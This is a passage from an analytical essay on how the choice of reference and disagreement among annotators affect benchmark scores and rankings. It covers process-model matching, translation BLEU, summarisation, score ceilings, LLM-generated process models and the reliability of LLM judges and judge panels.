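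One remedy is to keep several references and give each model its best score against any of them. If the original and Model A are both references, Model A scores 1, Model B 1/2 and Model C 2/5, which puts the faulty model last. But this works only if somebody thought of the coarse version beforehand. It does not help a modeller who merges "check" with "ship" instead.

### Counting the annotators' votes

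A benchmark can also record how many annotators support each part of the answer. *Probabilistic Evaluation of Process Model Matching Techniques* (Kuss, Leopold and colleagues, 2016) proposed this for software that finds corresponding tasks in two process models. One university's model has "Check documents", and another's has "Check if application is complete" and "Check if bachelor is sufficient". If checking the documents only means seeing whether they are all there, "Check if bachelor is sufficient" doesn't belong to the match. Two contests for such software, in 2013 and 2015, had used a single list of correct matches, although the organisers found no pair of process models on which two annotators fully agreed.

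In the new reference, each match *m* has a support value σ(*m*), which is the share of annotators who accept it. Let *M* be the matches a system returns and *V* all those that at least one annotator accepts. Then:

$$\text{ProP} = \frac{\sum_{m \in M} \sigma(m)}{\sum_{m \in M} \sigma(m) + |M \setminus V|} \qquad \text{ProR} = \frac{\sum_{m \in M} \sigma(m)}{\sum_{v \in V} \sigma(v)}$$

ProP is probabilistic precision and ProR is probabilistic recall. The term |*M* \ *V*| counts the returned matches that no annotator accepts, each of which incurs a penalty of one full point.

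The formulas also apply to the links in the clerk example. Suppose two of four annotators draw the original model, one draws Model A and one draws Model B.

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| ship → end | 1 |
| start → receive; receive → check | 3/4 each |
| check → ship | 1/2 |
| start → process; process → ship; check → pack; pack → ship | 1/4 each |

The support values add up to 4. Model A's three links have a total support of 1.5 and each has at least one vote, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 1.5/4. Model C has a support of 1.75, but no annotator drew its arrow from "receive" to "ship", so its precision is 1.75/2.75 and its recall is 1.75/4. The F1 scores are 0.55 for Model A and 0.52 for Model C, compared with 0.29 and 0.57 under the single reference. One annotator out of four reading the text coarsely is enough to put Model A, the sound model, ahead.

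One careless annotator is enough to undo this, because the support values depend only on how many people drew a link, not on whether they had a good reason. If one of the two people who drew the original model had forgotten the check and drawn Model C, Model C would score 0.70 and Model A 0.57.

### Sixteen systems in a new order

For the new reference, four researchers and four student assistants each went through 36 pairs of process models. The models describe how nine German universities admit graduate students, and each has 10 to 44 activities. Each annotator needed about an hour per pair. Together they accepted 879 matches, compared with 234 in the contest's reference. Only 495 of these 879 had support from at least half the annotators.

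The 2016 paper rescored the 12 systems from the 2015 contest. *A Probabilistic Evaluation Procedure for Process Model Matching Techniques* (Kuss, Leopold and colleagues, 2018) added four entries from a 2016 competition, the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative. It also introduced a second measure, the probabilistic distance, which adds up the squared differences between a system's answer for each match (1 or 0) and the match's support value, so a lower distance is better.

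The table shows how six of the 16 systems ranked under each procedure. The numbers of matches come from the competition's results page, OAEI (2016).

| System | Matches returned | Rank, contest reference | Rank, probabilistic F1 | Rank, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMM-NHCM | 220 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| LogMap | 267 | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| AML-PM | 579 | 14 | 5 | 14 |
| Match-SSS | 140 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| RMM-NLM | 164 | 3 | 14 | 7 |
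| pPalm-DS | 828 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Only pPalm-DS kept its rank on probabilistic F1. The paper's text mentions four unmoved systems, but that sentence comes from the 2016 version, where it was true of the 12 systems in that version. Of the 120 pairs of systems, 49 changed order, which isn't far from the 60 expected from shuffling the list.

Much of the change in the ranking comes from the formula, not the new reference. The ranking by distance uses the same eight annotators but orders only 21 pairs differently from the old ranking, and it returns AML-PM and Match-SSS to their old ranks.

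Adding a match that only one annotator in eight accepts raises a system's recall and can't lower its probabilistic precision. Systems that return many doubtful matches, such as AML-PM, therefore benefit, while cautious systems such as Match-SSS and RMM-NLM drop. Under the distance measure, the penalty is (7/8)², or about 0.77, for returning that match and only (1/8)², or about 0.02, for leaving it out. Kuss and colleagues recommend choosing between the measures according to how the matches will be used. A list that includes doubtful matches helps a person who will review it, but not a program that acts on it directly.

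A third procedure supports the same conclusion. *Ranking-based Evaluation of Process Model Matching*, by Kuss, Leopold and colleagues, compared the confidence values that seven systems report for each match with the annotators' support. Two of the 21 pairs of systems changed order relative to the ranking under the contest's reference, compared with six under probabilistic F1. AML came first and pPalm-DS last under all three procedures.

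The 2018 paper reports that probabilistic F1 settles after four annotators and the distance after about seven. These figures are probably too low for such a reference. The team calculated the value for four annotators by averaging over every possible group of four, which hides how much the groups differ, and a benchmark has only one group. The students in this study together accepted 825 different matches and the researchers 615, so a reference made by either half would have looked rather different.

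### Hiring different annotators

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) directly tests what happens when one group of annotators replaces another. Its main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts chose the better answer in each pair. A smaller dataset, MT-Bench, allowed a similar test with the benchmark's own authors and outside experts, who judged answers from six other models.

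The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the MultiPref comparisons, so a tie-breaking rule would have decided much of the result. Jha avoided this by using only the comparisons where each group was unanimous.

| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used | 2,885 | 246 |
| Groups gave different verdicts (including ties) | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Groups named opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
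| Language models that changed rank | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Unanimous comparisons are probably the easier ones, so the disagreement may well be larger across all comparisons. Yet the ranking by share of comparisons won stayed the same in both datasets. Reversals in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

This is the best evidence so far for the view that a ranking can survive a change of reference, but Jha argues that six language models make it too easy. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed each model's win rate by up to 2.8 percentage points. The difference between two models' changes had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two models that are 0.8 points apart, as one pair in MultiPref was, then have a 38% chance of changing places:

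$$P(\text{swap}) = P\left(Z > \frac{\text{gap}}{2.6}\right) = P\left(Z > \frac{0.8}{2.6}\right) \approx 0.38$$

Here *Z* is a standard normal variable. Jha extends the calculation to longer leaderboards by spreading more models evenly over the same range. The chance that at least one model changes rank is 28% for six models, 86% for ten and 99.97% for twenty.

Jha trusts this extrapolation because resampling the real data also gave 28% for six models, but that agreement looks like a coincidence. The formula's 28% assumes equal gaps of 4 points, while the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5. With the real gaps, the same formula gives about 61%. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, although models must get closer together when more of them share the same range.

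"At least one changes rank" is also a very strict test. On Jha's assumptions, about 13 of the 190 pairs in a twenty-model ranking would change order, and the other 93% would stay as they were. That is stable enough for someone who wants to know roughly which language models are good, but not for someone choosing between the models in fourth and fifth place.

The tie-breaking rule also affected the ranking. When Jha used all 10,461 comparisons, three of the four rules for settling split votes left the ranking unchanged, but one moved four of the six models, probably because annotators chose the second answer far more often than the first. That rule changed the ranking more than replacing all the annotators did, though such rules seldom get much attention in benchmarks.

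### Scoring against the whole spread of answers

A benchmark can test whether a system reproduces the spread of annotators' answers, instead of choosing between annotators. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) did this in *Rethinking Ground Truth* for questions on which people disagree. They used 300 TikTok posts about a state election in Saxony, which annotators had labelled on five yes-or-no questions. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was at least 0.667 for two of the questions, whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74). It was lower for whether a post was intolerant (0.48) and for two questions about kinds of entertainment (0.55 and 0.38).

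Six language models that can process video, three each from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL families, answered every question five times. On the two high-agreement questions, the team compared each model's majority answer with the annotators' majority. On the other three, it compared the model's share of "yes" answers with the annotators' share, using the Brier score, which is based on squared differences. If three of five annotators call a post intolerant, the share for a model that answers "yes" every time differs from theirs by 0.4, while the share for a model that answers "yes" three times out of five matches theirs.

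The study reports that larger models tended to do best where people agreed but often did worse than medium-sized ones where people disagreed. The next table leaves out the smallest model in each family.

| Model (billions of parameters) | F1: political | F1: Saxony | Brier: intolerant | Brier: entertainment questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.29; 0.26 |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.37; 0.25 |
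| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28; 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.26; 0.23 |

Higher is better for F1, and lower is better for the Brier score. Neither model family quite fits the description. The larger Gemma model had no lead to lose, since the medium one was already level or slightly ahead on the high-agreement questions. The largest Qwen model beat the medium one on four of the five questions and lost only on intolerance. The reversal on intolerance is striking, because Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model had the best score of all six models on that question despite being far behind on both high-agreement questions.

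We can't tell from the experiment whether human disagreement caused the reversal, because the questions and the scoring method changed together. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training a language model to follow instructions also makes it more confident, so it gives the same answer each time. The Brier score penalises this where people are divided, but a comparison of majority answers doesn't.

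### Bad references and narrow ones

Researchers in machine translation faced this problem much earlier, because a sentence has more than one good translation. For years their usual measure was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with one or more reference translations.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, kept the measure and changed the references. They took the 22 English-to-German systems entered in WMT 2019, an annual translation competition, and had linguists paraphrase the reference translations as much as possible without changing the meaning. Human translators tend to follow the word order and phrasing of the original, so their references favour systems that do the same. Many of the matches with the old references were stock phrases, such as the German for "he said", while matches with the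 paraphrases were more often names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

The effect was clearest for three related systems, two of which used techniques known to produce more natural German.

| | Basic system | With automatic post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0–100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, original reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

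The worst system scored highest against the original reference. The paraphrased reference gave the correct order, although the scores were only a third as high and very close together. A random ordering of three systems has a one in six chance of being correct, so this result would be weak evidence on its own.

Freitag and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well the scores of the competition's systems agreed with the human ranking. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 if as many pairs disagree as agree. Over all 22 systems, it rose only from 0.72 to 0.79 when the paraphrase replaced the original reference. But for the seven best systems, tau calculated from the published scores is about 0.2 with the original reference and 0.95 with the paraphrase. The system that people rated highest came sixth of those seven with the original reference. A high correlation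 across systems of widely varying quality can therefore come mostly from separating strong systems from weak ones.

Two further results make it harder to say what a good reference is. Human raters found the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the translations they came from, yet using the paraphrases as references produced better rankings of the systems. Giving BLEU all four references at once was no better than using the best paraphrase alone, since a system could still score points by matching the conventional wording.

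In news summarisation, many of the references were bad. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) examined two popular datasets whose creators had used highlights or opening sentences from news websites as summaries. Annotators judged only 37% of the sampled references in one dataset, XSUM, to be faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the summaries by an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. Across systems, a word-overlap score based on these references had a rank correlation (tau) of −0.27 with human ratings of faithfulness, so systems whose summaries were closer to the references tended to be less faithful.

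Zhang and colleagues then paid freelance writers for new summaries. When these were used as references, higher overlap scores clearly went with greater faithfulness. But when six annotators compared the freelancers' summaries with GPT-3's, they were evenly split overall and hardly agreed with one another (alpha 0.07), though each fairly consistently preferred one style. The new references had removed the errors but not the legitimate variation, so even a well-written summary was still only one of several acceptable answers.

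Both fields have since changed their methods. Translation researchers now mostly use trained neural networks or LLMs as metrics. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), metrics that use only the source text and the translation are nearly as good as those that also use a reference, and current metrics typically use a reference when there is one. References are still useful. Lavie (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, reports that LLMs did well at scoring whole systems, while older reference-based metrics were better at scoring individual segments of text. People also still do much of the judging. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) describes human evaluation for half of its 30 language pairs.

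In summarisation, researchers have started to let LLMs write the references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaces the datasets' own summaries with LLM-written ones because scores based on better references agree more closely with human ratings. *BLEUBERI* (2025) finds that even BLEU matches people's preferences between chatbot answers better when it has more LLM-written references. Using LLM-written references is cheap and avoids the worst of the old summaries, but it may favour systems that write like the LLM that supplied the references.

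### The ceiling on a score

When annotators disagree, no system can agree with all of them. If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic and four don't, the system's answer can match at most six of them, so its highest possible accuracy on that comment, measured against all ten, is 60%. Averaging the majority's share over all items gives the highest possible accuracy for the dataset.

Some of the four dissenters may have made a slip, which would make this ceiling too low. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, correct for slips by looking at annotators who saw the same item twice. Suppose an annotator departs from their usual answer with probability *f*. They will then contradict themselves at a rate of

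$$r = 2f(1-f)$$

because exactly one of the two answers has to be a slip. On comments where 55% to 60% of annotators agreed, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an *f* of about 0.18. With two possible labels, if a share *p* of the annotators chose a label, the share who would usually choose it is

$$p^* = \frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

For the comment with a 60% majority, removing the slips raises the ceiling to about 65%. About a third of the annotators still disagree with the majority.

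Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer. Its accuracy is 100% by definition when measured against the usual majority labels, but lower when measured against the annotators' individual answers, corrected for slips.

| Task | Accuracy of the ideal classifier |
|---|---|
| Which meaning of a word a sentence uses | 99.7% |
| What a small photograph shows | 91.1% |
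| Whether a web page contains adult content | 79.5% |
| Whether an article is credible | 62.6% |

The scores for toxic comments use a different measure, ROC AUC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. A real classifier scored 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against individual answers. The ideal classifier reached 0.734, only slightly higher.

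Gordon and colleagues present such figures as the highest any classifier could achieve, which is right for accuracy but not for ROC AUC. A classifier that gives each comment a graded score, such as the share of people who would find it toxic, can achieve a higher ROC AUC than one that outputs only yes or no. The correction for slips is also an estimate. When *f* was estimated another way, the ideal classifier's ROC AUC was 0.806.

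A system can score higher than the agreement between two annotators, which is sometimes taken as the ceiling. Suppose that 80% of annotators choose one answer on every item and 20% choose the other. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a system that always gives the majority's answer agrees with 80% of them. Similarly, a process modelling system that scored above PET's 0.67 for flow links might be closer to the experts' consensus than any one of them is, without being better than the experts.

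The ceiling also doesn't apply to a benchmark with one fixed reference. A system can in principle score 1 by learning the habits of whoever drew the reference, such as drawing one task per verb. The people who will use the diagrams still disagree, but the benchmark no longer measures their disagreement.

### When a ranking survives

Researchers can accept that absolute scores depend on the reference and still argue that they only need to know which system is better. If a reference lowers every system's score by 0.2, the order doesn't change. In the translation study, switching to the paraphrases cut BLEU by about two thirds but improved the ranking.

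The reply holds if a new reference changes all systems' scores by about the same amount, or if the gaps between the scores are larger than the differences in how much they change. Jha's six language models met the second condition, except for one or two close pairs. The best-matching and worst-matching systems also seem to have met it, since they kept their ranks under very different procedures while those in the middle changed rank.

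The same arithmetic limits how many systems a ranking can hold. With Jha's figures, two neighbours need a gap of about 4.3 points to keep the risk of a swap below 5%. The six models covered a range of about 20 points, which fits only five models that far apart. Adding systems makes a swap between some neighbours more likely. But a test with very few systems is weak evidence about stability, because few pairs could have changed order.

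A system may also do well on a small set of texts because they happen to suit it. If the difference between two systems' Jaccard scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across texts, the average difference over *n* texts has a standard error of 0.2/√*n*. That average needs to be about twice the standard error to be distinguishable from chance.

| Texts | Smallest gap in Jaccard that stands out |
|---|---|
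| 7 | 0.15 |
| 55 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.02 |

The 0.2 is an assumption, and a benchmark's developers could calculate the real value from their own scores. If it is roughly right, the seven PET texts were too few to distinguish between the better modelling systems, whose averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.59. The 55 texts in PMo would be enough to detect gaps of that size, but not much smaller ones.

More texts reduce this kind of error, but they don't help if the reference consistently favours one style, as the original clerk reference did when it put Model C ahead of Model A. With 400 texts, such a ranking would look more trustworthy because the error bars would be smaller. Process models are especially prone to this bias because a preference for coarse or fine tasks affects a system's whole output in the same direction, whereas many of the reversals in Jha's comparisons cancelled out.

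A benchmark's developers can find out which pairs of systems might swap ranks by having a second team draw more or less detailed references for a sample of the texts, then scoring every system against them. If two systems swap, their original order depended on how much detail the first team happened to use.

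## Automated systems as modellers and as judges

A program that follows fixed rules produces the same diagram from a text each time, so using one in a benchmark would at least avoid the variation between human modellers. A language model can produce different diagrams from the same text because it usually chooses its words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called the temperature. Its output also depends on the prompt and on the notation it has to use.

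### A hundred models of one text

In *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling*, Matei, Wong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 build a BPMN model 100 times from each of two Japanese cities' policies on diabetic kidney disease. They had no reference to compare the models against, so they ran every model on the same simulated patients and compared five results, such as how many people received health guidance. Two models that divide the work differently can still produce the same outcome for each patient, so differences in the level of detail should have little effect on the comparison.

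Both policies led to several distinct outcomes. In the first city, some models required patients to have both a diabetes diagnosis on their insurance receipts and abnormal laboratory values, while others required at least one of the two. Both readings are defensible because the policy lists the criteria without making clear how they combine. The team traced such differences to the sentences that caused them, had GPT-5.1 rewrite those sentences with the help of an official Tokyo programme, and generated 100 new models for each city. Each city's most common outcome then accounted for more than 90% of the new models in the first city and 70% in the second.

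The rewriting removed ambiguity, but it also changed the policy. The first city's policy selected people with a kidney function value between 30 and 60, while the rewritten text selects those below 45, so someone with a value of 50 no longer meets this criterion. The new models match each other more closely, but they partly represent a different policy.

One of the second city's ambiguities looks more like an error. The policy states that a person qualifies for a test if they are in category A or category B, and repeats this as a logical formula. One of the two models the team compared checked only category A. A human modeller who did that would have made a mistake, so variation between runs doesn't necessarily show that the text allows several readings.

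The team's summary measure needs some care too. It is the entropy of the outcomes, divided by its maximum for the number of distinct outcomes *K*:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 K}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of models with outcome *i*, and a low value is supposed to mean high consistency. Suppose 70 of 100 models agree. If the other 30 all share one other outcome, the value is 0.88, which counts as low consistency on the team's scale. If those 30 all have different outcomes, the value is 0.48, which counts as high consistency. The plain percentages are easier to trust, because 70% of the models agree in both cases.

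Matei and colleagues picked these policies because their results varied so much, and they note that other policies didn't show the effect as strongly. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much runs vary on an ordinary text.

### Prompts, notations and systems

Prompts can matter a great deal. In the test with reversed and shuffled processes, a stricter prompt halved the number of models that reverted to the familiar process. Measuring the effect of notation therefore requires keeping the prompt as constant as possible. Brissard and colleagues asked one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to model the 55 PMo texts in nine notations, using prompts of similar length and structure. The table shows six of the notations, with similarity to the reference in the last three columns.

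| Notation | Nodes per model (reference: 23.2) | Tasks | Gateways | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPMN | 12.7 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Graphviz | 15.2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Mermaid | 14.0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| POWL code | 13.8 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| JSON branches | 18.9 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| BPMN text | 19.3 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The choice of notation affected how the language model read the texts less than the overall scores suggest, although the best notation scored twice as high as the worst. The worst, POWL code, is written as Python programs, and 40% of them were invalid. If those scored zero, the valid ones averaged about 0.45, much like the other notations. Across the other eight notations, the similarity for tasks stayed between 0.48 and 0.52, but the results for gateways varied. The language model left out far fewer decisions when it used JSON branches or BPMN text,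 which both write each branch inside the decision it belongs to.

Even that advantage is uncertain. Two thirds of the reference models couldn't be converted into the branching notations, and Brissard and colleagues don't make clear whether they scored those notations on all 55 texts. If they used only the texts whose reference models could be converted, those texts may have been easier.

The generated models had about eight fewer nodes than the references on average, which explains only part of their low scores. With ordinary BPMN, the language model drew about 7.9 tasks per text, against 12.5 in the reference. If all of these had matched, the similarity for tasks would have been about 0.77 instead of 0.48. So more than half of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 comes from tasks that the language model drew but that didn't match the reference. The counts don't show whether the language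 model skipped work or merged it into fewer tasks.

There is less evidence about differences between systems. *Automated BPMN Model Generation from Textual Process Descriptions* compares three language models and finds that the quality of the diagrams depends on the language model and on how much information the description contains. Lauer and colleagues found that language models and human experts scored about equally well overall, with similar strengths and weaknesses, but that the language models' scores varied much more from diagram to diagram. An organisation that needs one good diagram might therefore reasonably prefer the expert.

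Comparisons between systems mix real differences with luck unless each system models each text several times. Suppose a system's score on a text has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. With one run each, the difference between two equally good systems then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a lead of 0.04 on that text is little evidence that the leading system is better. Averaging over texts helps if the benchmark has many of them.

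Turning the finished diagram back into prose and comparing it with the original text takes little effort and can catch some of the errors. A reader would probably notice that category B had disappeared. Rancea and colleagues report that current systems rarely include this step.

### Grading with and without a reference

Researchers also use language models to grade output. An LLM judge receives the task, the answer and instructions, and returns a verdict such as "yes", "4 out of 5" or "the first answer is better". If it also receives a reference, it can recognise that "check order" and "verify the order" mean the same thing. But it may still mark down Model A, the sound model that merged two steps, if the instructions are to grade how close the answer is to the reference. Without a reference, Model A has a fairer chance, but the score depends on the judge's reading of the text instead of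 the benchmark team's.

Automated systems are attractive partly because they are cheap. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, collected 640,000 language-model responses for about $400, or roughly six cents per hundred. No team could hire people at that price. LLM judges also tend to match people's preferences better than older measures based on overlapping words or similar meanings, according to Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) in *Rating Roulette*.

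Consistency is a less certain advantage of automated judges. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judges often give the same item different scores on different runs, and that in the worst case the scores are almost arbitrary. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared verdicts across languages.

 The 2025 study covered five language models, five tasks and 25 languages, and found an average Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.3.

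An average can also hide inconsistency. A judge contradicts itself if it prefers summary A to B, B to C and C to A. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found overall violation rates of 0.8% to 4.1%, yet between 33% and 67% of the documents had at least one such circle. This is possible because each document has many groups of three summaries. Ten summaries form 120 groups, so a 1% rate would mean about one circle per document. This may not matter to someone who only wants an average score, but no ranking of the three summaries in a circle can match all the judge's preferences.

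### Repeatable verdicts

Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable but not necessarily more valid, since a judge can make the same error every time, such as classifying a merged task as missing.

UPHELD, a dataset of conversations, shows how easily modelling and judging get confused. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had professional writers compose dialogues and language models write alternative next turns. Five annotators then rated how similar each alternative was in content and style to the writer's own turn, the reference, and whether it was reasonable. In one dialogue about a broken printer, an annotator gave the alternative 3 out of 5 for content similarity but called it reasonable.

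To show that the writer's turn should be the standard, the team had GPT-4o write two continuations for each of 100 turns and then judge whether their content was similar. GPT-4o judged them similar in 93% of cases, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. But this measures GPT-4o's consistency as judged by GPT-4o, and two professional writers might well have helped the customer in different ways.

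### Judges do better where people agree

The annotators in UPHELD often disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.33, and all five gave the same answer for only about a quarter of the items. Subasic and colleagues grouped the items by how much the annotators agreed and checked how often an LLM judge gave the annotators' most common answer. The "people" column seems to show the average share of annotators who gave that answer.

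| Agreement among annotators | People | Judge, 1–5 scale | Judge, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| Three or four of five | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Some of the rise is expected, because an answer that wins with only two votes has weak support. A judge that behaved like one more annotator would roughly match the "people" column. The judge on the five-point scale stayed below it throughout, although the comparison slightly favours the people, because each person's vote helped to choose the winner. Even when all five people agreed, the judge gave a different grade more than a third of the time, which is hard to explain as legitimate variation.

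The yes/no judge did much better, but its task was easier, since random guessing would be right half the time. The top row is puzzling because when five people answer yes or no, at least three of them always agree. The team must have converted finer grades or used items with missing labels.

The judge's correlation with people's content ratings also depended on the prompt, ranging from 0.23 to 0.40 across the four prompts the team used. Asking the yes/no judge to explain its verdict lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.23. The same request made no difference on a second dataset, so a prompt that works well on one set of texts may not be the best one for another. A simple comparison of embeddings reached 0.58 on UPHELD, higher than any of the judges, which goes against the general advantage that Haldar and Hockenmaier describe.

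### The spread of people's answers

Even a judge that finds the most popular answer may not show how divided people are. Inoshita and colleagues tested this with 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled with emotions by three to five annotators. Four language models each labelled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. The team compared each emotion's share of the models' labels with its share of the annotators' labels, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

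The average divergence was between 0.45 and 0.59 for the four language models, compared with 0.30 for RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the same kind of labels. The language models were also poor at identifying which comments divide people. Their uncertainty had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa.

Even on comments where all annotators agreed, the language models' divergence was 0.31 to 0.56, although the paper's title suggests that they at least get the main label right. If a language model always repeated its answer, a value of 0.31 would mean that it missed the unanimous label on 31% of those comments. RoBERTa's value was 0.10, so the labels were learnable.

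All four language models moved further from the human distributions when the temperature fell from 1 to 0. Still, raising the temperature isn't a substitute for asking more people. It makes the model's choice more random, whereas people may disagree because they know or care about different things.

### When automated annotators disagree

Different language models also label the same item differently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five models judge whether chatbot answers about drugs and weapons were safe. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the items, including pairs from the same developer. The models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B, are now old or small, and the dataset came without detailed guidelines, so better models or clearer rules might well reduce the conflicts.

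Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models disagreed less than people did on safety labels, and conclude that new human annotators would probably change even more labels. This seems plausible, but lower disagreement is only an advantage if the shared answers are good.

The team also studied why people disagreed, using 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated. They trained a simple set of rules to imitate each annotator, then looked for rules that experts' labels didn't support. Some annotators had mistakenly marked a conversation as unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to rate the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the instructions left it unclear whether that was acceptable. A benchmark that takes the majority vote doesn't separate these mistakes from disagreements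 over unclear instructions.

### Panels of judges

One response to an unreliable judge is to add more judges and let them vote. This works well if they make different mistakes. If their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, a panel of *k* judges is worth about this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 for a panel of nine judges, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. These items are worth checking by hand, because the judges may share a bias or the reference may be wrong.

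*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measures how well a panel reflects a divided group of people, which votes against a single reference can't show. It uses three language-inference tasks from ChaosNLI, with 1,000 items each and 100 human labels per item. Li, Yu and Li compared the panel's distribution of labels with the people's, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close.

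Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% between three labels. If every judge on the panel picks the most popular label, the squared error is

$$(1-0.6)^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26.$$

The expected error of *m* randomly chosen people is

$$\frac{1-(0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2)}{m} = \frac{0.54}{m}.$$

The panel is therefore equivalent to about 2.1 people (0.54/0.26). This holds whether it has three judges or 32, and even though all of them found the majority's answer.

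The real panel of 32 judges was worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. Li and colleagues estimate that unlimited similar judges would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a set of comments rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 was worth 1.5 people.

These figures are also a good argument for LLM judges. On all three language-inference tasks, the panel came closer to the distribution of human labels than two randomly chosen people would. Many datasets have only three to five annotators per item, and PET had three. If a project can afford only one or two, a panel may do at least as well on a task like this, but it can't replace ten or more.

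Choosing judges carefully helps more than adding new ones. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The best swaps removed judges from the top six and brought in others ranked 15th or lower, whose errors overlapped less with the rest. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but without adding any judges.

### More than one correct grade

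Researchers usually compare an automated judge's grades with people's before trusting it. The comparison assumes that each item has one correct grade. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where several grades are reasonable. Model A is such a case, because a careful person could judge it detailed enough for a manager but not for the human resources department.

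Suppose a team wants to choose between two automated judges and has ten process models to test them on. Four are clearly detailed enough, two clearly aren't, and four could get either grade. The human annotators have to give each model one grade, and they happen to grade the four borderline models as detailed enough.

| Process models | People's single grade | Reasonable grades | Judge X | Judge Y |
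|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clearly good | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 clearly bad | no | no | no | yes |
| 4 borderline | yes | yes or no | no | yes |
| **Matches people's single grade** | | | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| **Gives a reasonable grade** | | | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The usual test selects Judge Y, which approves everything, including the two bad models. Judge X makes no mistakes and is passed over only because it is stricter on the borderline cases. If the annotators had marked every grade they considered reasonable, a set of grades that Guerdan and colleagues call a response set, the team would have chosen Judge X.

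In the worst case across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges selected with the usual test performed 31% worse than those selected with response sets. One weakness of response sets is that an annotator who ticks both boxes to save effort makes every judge look good on that item.

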